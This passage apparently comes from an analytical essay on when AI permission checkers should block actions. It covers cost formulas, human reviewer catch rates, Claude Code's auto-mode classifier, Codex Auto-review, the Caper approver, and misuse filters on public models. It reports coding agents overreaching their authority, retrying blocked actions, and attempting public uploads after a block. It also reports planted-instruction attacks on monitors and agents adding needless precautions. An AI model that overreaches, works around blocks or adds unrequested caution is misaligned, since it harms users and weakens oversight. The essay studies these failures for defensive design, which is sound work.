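| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | never | H from 0.16 to 3.3 |

At a base rate of one in 1,000, asking the weaker reviewer is worthwhile only when blocking and allowing cost almost the same. Asking is never best if h is below a/((1 − p)C), which is 12% at that base rate and 31% at one in 100. This minimum is higher at one in 100 because more of the flags are correct, so blocking without asking wastes less.

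The table also shows that, under these assumptions, review is most useful for actions of moderate harm, contrary to the common advice to send the most dangerous actions to a person. When H is above 42, blocking outright is better than using even a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions, because the 10% that the reviewer misses do more harm than all the wrongful blocks.

Real reviewers also reject some harmless actions. If they reject a share r of them, asking costs an extra (1 − p)rC and is the best option over a narrower range. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar condition for checking fields that software has read from documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different stakes, review costs and reviewers. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) found in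 an environmental case study that handing cases to a reviewer improved accuracy only if the reviewer was correct about 93% of the time.

The 13.6% may be too low for a reviewer of flagged actions. The testers met one dangerous command among routine prompts, whereas one in six flagged actions in the worked example is harmful, and people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which rarity alone raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%, mainly because people demanded stronger evidence before reporting a target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding targets throughout the task improved detection. The benefit seems to have come from making targets appear more common, and it was mostly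 limited to targets that resembled the added ones.

The claim that a flag would have the same effect on someone reading commands is an inference, and a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), gives some reason to doubt it. Most respondents were very or extremely worried about unsafe commands, but those who knew of more incidents were no more careful when approving actions. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A deployer who wants to know h has to measure it on flagged actions.

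Better displays may lower the cost of asking without raising the catch rate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lists a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the worked example, halving the cost of asking, a, to 0.05 would widen the weaker reviewer's range from 4.3–4.9 to about 2.1–5.2. The rule treats the catch rate, h, as fixed, but reviewers have limited time and may catch a smaller share of errors as they get more questions.

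### Errors accumulate over long tasks

A false positive rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but a coding agent may make hundreds of calls in one task. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in 200 harmless calls is

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%.

Longer tasks also have a higher chance of harm. At a base rate of one in 1,000, a 200-call task has an 18% chance of containing a harmful action and a 3% chance of containing one that the checker misses. On average, the checker prevents 0.17 harmful actions per task and wrongly blocks 0.8 harmless ones. That is again 4.8 wrongful blocks for each harmful action prevented, so a longer task doesn't change the case for blocking as long as the costs simply add up.

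If a block ends the task, C is the value of all the unfinished work, and more than half of these long, harmless tasks would fail. For this reason, Anthropic returns denials to the agent as messages. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex recovers from most denials in the same way. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Anthropic's checker, about 10% of sessions include a denial. Some of those denials were presumably right, but false positives alone would produce that share if each session had about 26 harmless checked calls.

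The assumption that a checker's errors are independent is probably false. A checker that misreads a project's deployment script may block it every time the agent runs it. At the same average error rate, clustered errors disrupt fewer tasks but disrupt each one more, because a retry meets the same refusal. Harms can also compound. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a case in which the harm from each unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews, because later steps rely on earlier mistakes. For an agent whose harm per action starts at a third of the cost of a review, the lowest-cost policy in that model is to review about a fifth of its actions, whereas it would be to review none if harm didn't compound.

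A long task gives a checker more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait for further signals before responding to a suspected hacker, rather than acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. With the branch checker's error rates, a second independent flag would raise p from 17% to about 98%. But waiting helps only if the harm takes several steps, and a single command can delete the branches.

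### Estimating harm

The rule requires someone to estimate harm as a number, and people may disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones.

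For many decisions, a rough estimate is enough. If the break-even point is 4.8, the decision is the same whether a deletion is 50 or 500 times as bad as a retry. Precision matters only for actions near the break-even point, where a mistake in either direction does little harm. An error in the base rate is more dangerous, because changing the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 shifts the break-even point a hundredfold.

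The estimate of p must also stay separate from the costs. Kudum and colleagues asked four AI code reviewers for the probability that a patch would fail its tests. They then repeated the question, changing only the prompt's cost information so that accepting a bad patch was ten times as costly as rejecting a good one, and giving the matching threshold. The probability should have stayed the same because the evidence was identical, but it changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. For three of the four reviewers, that was clearly more than the variation between repeats of the same prompt. When ordinary code applied the ten-to-one rule to the estimates from the equal-cost prompt, losses fell for all four. It is therefore safer to have the model estimate the risk without seeing the costs, and to apply the costs afterwards in code.

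### Reversible actions

Being able to undo an action lowers H, often by more than a better checker lowers p. Let D be the lasting damage if nobody can undo the action, R the cost of undoing it, and u the probability that undoing it fails. Then

H = uD + (1 − u)R.

Suppose D is 100 and R is 2, in units of C. If recovery fails 2% of the time, H is about 4, and allowing a flagged action is better in the worked example. If it fails 5% of the time, H is about 7, and blocking is better.

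Several systems build reversibility into their rules. The guard in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a Microsoft interface for agents that use a web browser, requests human approval for irreversible or potentially harmful actions. Anthropic grades harm from 0 to 10 and gives fully reversible changes to a user's local workspace a 0. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that run networks and cloud services, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend that any change by such an agent reach a small part of the system first, with conditions that trigger an automatic return to the old configuration.

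Backups can fully undo some harms, such as a deleted branch, but not others, such as a password posted on a public website. Recovery also depends on someone noticing the problem before the backup expires, so u may be higher than a test of the backup would suggest.

### Who bears the cost of a wrongful block

The rule minimizes total losses only if the party that sets the threshold bears all of H and C, or counts other people's losses as its own. In the worked example, a company that bears all of H but only a tenth of C would block once H passed 0.48C, instead of 4.8C. If it bore none of C, it would minimize its own losses by blocking everything. A developer who is judged on finished work and never has to repair the damage has an incentive to block too little.

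Elkan's bank comes fairly close to the ideal, because it pays for the fraud and also risks losing the customer. A deployer that runs coding agents for its own staff is in a similar position, because it loses both the working time and the deleted branches. This supports letting deployers set the threshold when the harm stays inside their organisation. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) lets each operator choose the tolerated error rate, on the grounds that a two-person startup and a regulated bank need not accept the same risk. The argument is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, since the deployer then has reason to set the threshold too high.

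### If the harm is large enough, why not block everything?

The rule places no limit on H, so anyone who can describe a bad enough outcome can apparently use it to justify any amount of blocking. In the worked example, an action the checker has not flagged still has about a 1 in 5,900 chance of being harmful. Once H exceeds about 5,900C, blocking every action is therefore better under the rule than relying on the checker.

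Two experiments had similar results. Turan weighted missing one of the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest total penalty referred almost everything to a human. Kudum and colleagues combined a reviewer's estimate with a second model's score. The combination accepted between 58% and 68% of patches when wrongly accepting a patch counted the same as wrongly rejecting one, but none when wrongly accepting one counted ten times as much.

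Both results depend heavily on the test data. Turan had labelled 83 of his 125 actions as needing approval or a block. In the other experiment, half of the patches were bad by design, so the rule would accept a patch only if the evidence lowered its probability of failure from 50% to below 9.1%. If one patch in 100 were bad, a typical patch would be below that threshold before anyone checked it.

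A stronger reply is that H and p must refer to the same event. The assumed one in 1,000 covers every harmful action, and most of those may be minor. Suppose that one harmful action in 10,000 is a catastrophe that does a million times C in harm, and that the rest do 5C each. The average H is then about 105C, which is high enough to justify blocking flagged actions but far too low to justify blocking every action. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a catastrophe a hundred times worse would raise the average to about 10,000C. But it does shift the argument from how bad a catastrophe would be to how likely it is, and a test on 52 harmful actions provides almost no evidence about events that rare.

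Blocking can also cause extreme harm. A checker that stops every change to a server also stops the urgent repair of a security hole. Anyone who counts unlikely catastrophes from allowing an action has to count those from blocking it too, so the estimated harm from blocking may grow along with the estimated harm from allowing.

More caution also has a regular downside in ordinary work. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tasks in which the files or instructions made a precaution unnecessary, for example by stating that another system already ran the tests. Depending on the model and the tool it ran in, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% to 58.7% of runs, and developers rated their satisfaction with such work 1.27 points lower on a five-point scale. The paper cites an older observation from risk management that mitigation has no natural stopping point,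 so someone has to decide how much to do by weighing the burden against the risk.

### Fixed prohibitions

What survives of the objection supports banning narrow classes of action. Blocking a whole class beats letting the checker judge each case when

H/C > (1 − b)/b × (1 − f)/(1 − t),

where b is now the base rate within the class. For all of the agent's actions, this gives the figure of 5,900. For a class in which half of the proposed actions are harmful, it gives 5.9, if the checker's error rates are the same there. A ban on sending credentials to unknown servers could easily pass that test, while a ban on running commands would not.

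A classifier that judges case by case can also misjudge consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. A "hard deny" rule avoids this error because it applies regardless of consent, and Anthropic now uses one to block sending code or secrets outside the organisation.

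Irreversible actions should also be treated differently when deciding whether past approvals justify automatic approval. Under the scheme in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, a class of actions earns automatic approval after enough consecutive human approvals, and one rejection resets the count. At the error rates the scheme tolerates, reaching the required run takes an expected 202 approvals for documentation changes and 965 for business logic changes. Irreversible actions never qualify under the scheme, because a clean record doesn't make them recoverable.

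A ban also applies to cases its writers did not foresee, such as the cabin upgrades that the airline gate refused. It also needs a way to recognise the class of actions it covers, and the tests available to stand in for a rule like "never leak information" can block a good deal of legitimate work. Bans therefore work best where a checker can identify the class from the action itself, legitimate uses are rare, and those with a legitimate use can reach their goal by another route.

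A deployer can weigh the losses from allowing and blocking an action while also setting fixed limits on risk. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes a gate for agents that act on stored information, which may be out of date. An action goes ahead only if its expected loss is no greater than the loss from holding back, and if both the expected loss and the probability of serious harm are below fixed limits. These limits apply however valuable the action is. But the gate relies on an estimate of the probability of harm, so an underestimate can let through a catastrophic action that a ban on a named command would have stopped.

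## Blocking agents: permission classifiers in coding tools

The branch checker is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Before auto mode, users could answer frequent permission prompts, confine the agent to a sandbox that they had to configure for each new capability, or turn the prompts off. Anthropic built auto mode mainly for people who had turned them off. The case for letting the classifier block actions therefore depends on whether a user previously read every command carefully or had no check at all.

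Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the setting as a research preview on the company's Team plan. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making it the default on its individual and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the built-in starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Manual mode is still the starting mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for health data and for scripted runs that don't specify a mode.

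### How an action reaches the classifier

Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

1. It applies any rules that the user or organisation has written to allow an action, deny it or force a prompt. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the commands that can do the most damage.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project. Anthropic's reason is that users can review such edits through version control, which records every change to the code.
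3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and the delegation of work to a second agent.

In the classifier's fast first stage, a language model gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. To limit computing costs, Anthropic runs the second stage only when the first raises a doubt. The model then gets the same material with an instruction to reason carefully.

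In Anthropic's original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed tool outputs because they could contain instructions planted by an outsider. Including both made the classifier do worse on Anthropic's test set of overreaching actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

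This design has a known drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier has no way to distinguish an ID the agent found in a query from one it invented. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing facts, such as the project's instruction file, whether a repository is public, and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

The classifier checks the action against blocking rules, then exceptions, then the user's intent. The original list had more than twenty blocking rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or credentials, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Users can also add restrictions in conversation, so if a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks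 pushes that the default rules would allow. The classifier finds these restrictions by rereading the conversation at each check, so they can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### What happens after a block

After a block, the agent receives a reason, now usually just the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the software prompted the user for the next step.

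Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, pause auto mode and bring back the prompts. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. These limits guard against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. They also help when the classifier is wrong, since Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems.

A scripted run may have nobody to hand control to. Anthropic originally ended such a run when it reached the limit, but now the agent keeps working while the blocked action stays blocked. An overeager agent can therefore keep trying. If the classifier caught 83% of harmful actions and its errors were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of five harmful attempts would get through.

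If the classifier doesn't return a readable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. A block under a "hard deny" rule stands until the user leaves auto mode or runs the command themselves.

### What the published error rates measure

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of material:

| Material | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
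| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage releases about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags, along with about 11% of the real overreaching ones.

There are two reasons to treat the 17% with caution besides the small number of real overreaching actions. An employee refused each of the 52 actions or someone flagged it later, so the set excludes any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set, which may make the classifier look better than it would on new cases. The false positive rate is based on far more data, but all of it comes from one company's staff. Customers may see more wrongful blocks if the classifier doesn't recognize their servers and repositories.

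Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. Consent is harder to judge than danger, which usually shows in the command itself, because it depends on what the user meant by an earlier sentence and how much that sentence covered. For example, a user who approved one forced overwrite has not approved the next. The airline guard that received only the booking call had none of the conversation to judge consent from. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages, but people seldom state the limits of what they are agreeing to.

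Anthropic tried to correct these errors by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current rules require more from the user, who must name the exact target and whose permission normally covers only one action. This should reduce the misses, but it will also block more actions that users had agreed to.

The classifier has also improved against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the environment it was protecting, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

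### Human reviewers on the same commands

To compare the classifier with the people it replaces, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

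The testers refused 143 (13.6%) of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

By these counts, the same testers would also have added little as a second check. They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Blocking every command that either the testers or auto mode refused would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

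Results from a test environment are limited evidence about real work. The testers were not protecting their own code, and someone with a production database at stake might read more closely. The commands were clearly dangerous, which is the kind the classifier catches best, and the study largely avoided the disputes over consent that account for most of its known misses. The 89% also does not account for false positives, since a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the average can't show whether everyone reads prompts occasionally or a few people read every prompt. A deployer with careful staff can't assume that 13.6% applies to them.

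Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, there was harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Manual sessions had a higher rate of unrequested harm at every level of severity.

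These sessions involved real code, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so people who turned on auto mode that spring may have done different work from people who didn't. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the auto mode figure will look lower even if the classifier prevents nothing.

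### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left it unclear what the user had authorised. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work, varying how explicit the request was, how many items it could cover and whether the system was shared. Each environment mixed items the user had authorised with similar ones that belonged to someone else or fell outside the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers compared each of auto mode's decisions with a fixed list of permitted targets.

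| Task | Overreaching actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel old computing jobs | 17 of 32 (53.1%) | 6 of 57 (10.5%) |
| Delete old branches | 17 of 22 (77.3%) | 2 of 10 (20.0%) |
| Restart unhealthy services | 3 of 4 (75.0%) | 13 of 40 (32.5%) |
| Delete old stored files | 78 of 84 (92.9%) | 1 of 4 (25.0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Branch deletion and job cancellation both appear among the incidents that Anthropic designed auto mode to block.

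Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. The agent made 93 of its 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which auto mode allows without a check, and 51 of those edits overreached. The test environment encouraged this because it kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project, and the agent often edited those records when it could not find the usual command. Many projects contain little besides source code, but in projects whose files control running systems, an edit can take effect before anyone reviews it in version control.

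Most of the gap comes from the test material. On the 160 actions that the classifier did examine, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. It blocked acceptable actions slightly more often than overreaching ones, so across these tasks a block was no evidence that the agent had exceeded its authority. Job cancellation was an exception, where the classifier blocked overreaching actions clearly more often than acceptable ones. The reverse was true for service restarts, partly because the agent retried blocked commands one at a time and each retry counted as another wrongful block.

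Auto mode's design explains much of this. The agent learns from a tool's output whether a job belongs to the user, but Anthropic withholds that output from the classifier. Kang and colleagues' formula for guards without access to the history applies here too, since the same command can be right or wrong depending on a fact the classifier never receives. The classifier can, however, recognise a setting that looks risky. When the researchers moved the same tasks from a low-impact system to a shared or production one, it blocked 34.8% of acceptable actions, up from 9.2%, but still missed 74.7% of overreaching actions, down from 88.1%.

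Ji and colleagues stress that their rates don't contradict Anthropic's and don't predict performance on everyday work. More than half of the actions in their test overreached, which would be very unusual in normal use. They ran each prompt once, with one agent model, and relied on an AI judge that agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled actions. They also tested the classifier as it stood in April, before Anthropic gave it more context and moved it to a newer default model.

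Agents also seldom hold back on their own when given requests like these. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and a third tool 2,208 variants of 69 maintenance tasks, with no approval step. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 55.8% to 67.8%, depending on the tool and model, affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. Hints that a mistake would affect other people barely reduced the agents' readiness to act.

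### Judging effects instead of commands

A classifier that reads commands can also miss what a command will do, because the command may run code that its text doesn't show. Suppose a user asks an agent to remove old build files, and the agent runs the project's cleaning command. Depending on how the project defines that command, it might delete only the build files, or it might delete the source code too.

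*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an approver that runs a command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, cuts off its network access and executes the command there, holding back the output. It records which files changed, which credentials the command read and which connections it attempted, and summarizes these effects in a short report. A separate model compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the new state and releases the output. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

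The researchers used two benchmarks. The first, SABER, contains 682 tasks in which the obvious way to fulfil a request does harm. The second has 102 tasks in which a tool does hidden damage, each paired with a version that has the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | Hidden-damage tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
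| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper in the researchers' own setup | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because the researchers changed only the approver. They ran both auto mode's classifier and Caper on the same OpenAI model, so the result is good evidence that observing effects helps but weak evidence of how often Anthropic's own product fails.

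A further experiment compared observing a command's effects with predicting them. Without the report of effects, Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. When the model predicted the effects from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and wrongful blocks fell to 1.0%. Compared with prediction, observation mainly helped the approver let harmless commands through.

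The timing of the judgement also matters. After each command, another system in the comparison shows the agent what the command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 hidden-damage tasks, but 35.3% of the 102 ended in harm.

Caper adds little delay, about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one, on top of the time the approver takes to decide. Its main weakness is that a snapshot can restore only what is inside the workspace. Shared branches are stored on a server, so with the network cut off, Caper would record an attempted connection and the approver would again have to judge the command itself. Ligatti and colleagues described this limit for monitors that hold back actions that need an outside response. Caper also leaves direct file edits to the surrounding software, and neither benchmark includes an attacker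 who adapts to it.

Observation also cannot settle whether the user consented. A report can show that a command deleted three database tables, but the approver still has to work out whether the user wanted them deleted.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI instead applies review at the edge of the sandbox. *Auto-review* explains that the reviewing agent in Codex examines requests such as running a command outside the sandbox or reaching a blocked network address. Here too, an overreaching edit inside the workspace goes unreviewed.

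The reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It gets the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make its own read-only checks, so it could find out who owns a job before allowing the agent to cancel it. However, text from the agent or from an outsider can reach the reviewer, a risk that Anthropic wanted to avoid and OpenAI accepts.

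After a refusal, the agent must find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer examines it again and can still refuse.

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions. It also caught 99.3% of synthetic attacks through planted instructions in three categories, and 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Auto mode caught 83% of overreaching actions, but Anthropic measured that on real incidents, which may be harder to catch than synthetic ones. Auto mode caught 94.3% of Anthropic's synthetic data leaks.

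One evaluation did test both products on the same attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the models rather than their approvers. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, 19.03% succeeded, so Auto-review and the sandbox together cut the rate by about 69%.

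OpenAI has been slower to make its reviewer the norm. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends starting with approval prompts to the user for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to turn on Auto-review in the settings.

### Which reviewer a classifier should replace

Anthropic itself says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all prompts, and arguably a step backwards for people who read every command carefully. The cost rule shows how large the stakes must be before careful reading is worth the trouble. Assume again that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that a review costs a tenth as much as a wrongful block. The expected losses over 1,000 actions are:

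- Classifier: 0.17H + 4C
- Reviewer who catches a share h: (1 − h)H + 100C

A reviewer who catches 13.6% does worse than the classifier at any value of H. One who catches everything does better only when H is above about 565C, and one who catches 90% only when H is above about 1,370C. If a wrongful block means one retry, H is below both thresholds for most coding work, but the loss of a production database could easily exceed them. This fits Anthropic's advice to keep manually reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems.

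The result depends on how well the classifier performs on the work at hand. With the error rates and mix of actions from the stress test, a reviewer who catches 90% is better when H exceeds about 0.03C. Ambiguous requests about shared systems therefore need a careful person even when the possible damage is moderate. The user also knows what the request meant, which no classifier can look up.

The testers' decline from 17% to 5% supports the concern that careful reviewers don't stay careful. But auto mode still follows written rules that force a prompt, so a team can let the classifier handle routine commands and have a person review, say, every production deployment. None of the studies described here tested whether people read such rare prompts more carefully.

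Ji and colleagues, who ran the stress test on auto mode, suggest asking the user for confirmation instead of refusing when a high-risk action may be authorised. In their test, replacing all 49 blocks with prompts would have let users approve the 22 blocked actions that were acceptable. The 115 overreaching actions that auto mode allowed would still have run without a prompt.

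## Blocking users: misuse filters on public models

A misuse filter on a public model blocks the user's own request. If someone asks Claude Fable 5 for help with malware and a classifier flags the request, they can't clear the block by confirming that they want the help. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, blocks an agent on the user's behalf, and the user can usually clear the block by naming the action they want.

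Blocking an agent and blocking a user need different justifications. An agent that deletes the wrong branches has failed at its task, so a checker that stops it serves the user's wishes. A misuse filter goes against the user's wishes, so it has to be justified by the interests of other people.

### The argument for a veto over a person

Anthropic's published reasons for its filters amount to an argument with four premises:

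1. The request could lead to serious harm to third parties, and the model would make that harm more likely.
2. The user cannot consent to the harm on those people's behalf.
3. The provider cannot verify what the user intends.
4. The filter separates dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough that blocking does more good than harm.

If all four are true, a provider may block a request even when the person who sent it is probably innocent.

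A filter protects people only if the model would otherwise give a malicious person help that they could not get elsewhere, such as from a search engine. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 calls this help uplift. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes an exercise that measured something similar in biology. Six teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist outperformed all three teams that had one, which suggests that the unfiltered model made up for the missing expertise. However, the exercise involved only six teams, and they were designing a defence rather than a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, but was much less sure of this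 than it had been for earlier models.

A model provides less uplift as other tools improve. In a draft scale for rating ways around its filters, Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. When no other tool could find the flaw, a technique that got a model to find it would have been rated severe. The same technique scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. By the same reasoning, a filter is no longer justified once freely available models can give the same help.

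A company that hires testers to break into its own network has agreed to the possible harm, but nobody can agree on behalf of the people an engineered virus might infect. Anthropic classes such network testing as "high-risk dual use" and writes that the legitimate and harmful cases differ only in context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose authorisation. For now it intends to block all such testing on Fable 5, even when authorised, because it lacks good enough controls to limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy.

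That problem is hard because honest and dishonest users can send the same words. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. People with harmful aims can describe their work in the same way. Claude Code's classifier can rely on what the user says because it protects the user, but a misuse filter has to allow for the user being the threat. Leaving the decision to the main model would not solve this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later version, the underlying model is somewhat more likely than the less capable Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't check. Providers can instead verify identities, as OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program do, according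 to The Context (2026). But a user's identity is only indirect evidence of what they will do with the answer.

The last premise is the easiest to satisfy and to abuse. If the possible harm is catastrophic, the cost rule can justify a filter even when nearly all its blocks are mistakes, so the rule alone would support almost any filter. The premise therefore needs a comparison with other filters the provider could use. If a narrower filter would catch the same harmful requests, the broader one's extra blocks prevent no additional harm.

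### Protecting users from themselves and providers from rivals

The consent premise fails when the user is the only person at risk. An adult who asks a model to explain their own lab results bears most of the consequences of a bad answer and has agreed to take that risk. A provider may still have reason to step in if the user is a child or in crisis, because the user may be less able to decide for themselves, but a block could leave them with no help.

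Anthropic did not build Fable 5's new classifiers for such cases. When it found in testing that the model responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, it mainly changed the standing instructions the model receives in the Claude app, which alters the model's answers without blocking them. The biology filter did block many health questions at launch, but only as a side effect of protecting other people.

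Two of Fable 5's filters protect a product Anthropic sells. One targets distillation, the large-scale use of a model's answers to train a competing model. The other covers work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic's stated reason for both is that third parties could be harmed if rivals build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards.

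This case is weaker than the one for biology. For anyone to be hurt, a rival has to build a dangerous system with Claude's help, release it with poor safeguards and lose control of how people use it. Anthropic is uncertain how severe the risk from faster AI development is. It also gains financially if its rivals progress more slowly, whereas it loses customers by filtering weapons research, so outsiders have reason to want more evidence from it here.

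A simpler justification is that a company may decline to help its competitors. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A company can enforce a contract even when there is no threat to third parties, but customers must be able to tell when it is doing so, so that they can object or buy from someone else. The contract therefore doesn't justify a restriction that users can't detect, such as the one Fable 5 launched with.

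### Fable 5 from launch to pause

In April 2026, Anthropic gave the first model of this class only to selected cyber defenders and makers of critical software, and said that a general release would have to wait for stronger safeguards. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it reassigned staff to double the number of people working on these safeguards. It launched Fable 5 on June 9 and gave vetted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer restrictions.

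In Anthropic's apps, Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and suspected distillation attempts, to Claude Opus 4.8, and users received a notice. Developers who connected their own software to the model got a block with a stated reason, unless they had set up a fallback. Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It had tuned them cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and it warned that they would catch harmless requests.

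Security researchers soon reported harmless requests that the filter blocked. SC World quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, as saying that the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the filter. Anthropic classifies secure coding as a benign use that the filter is not meant to stop.

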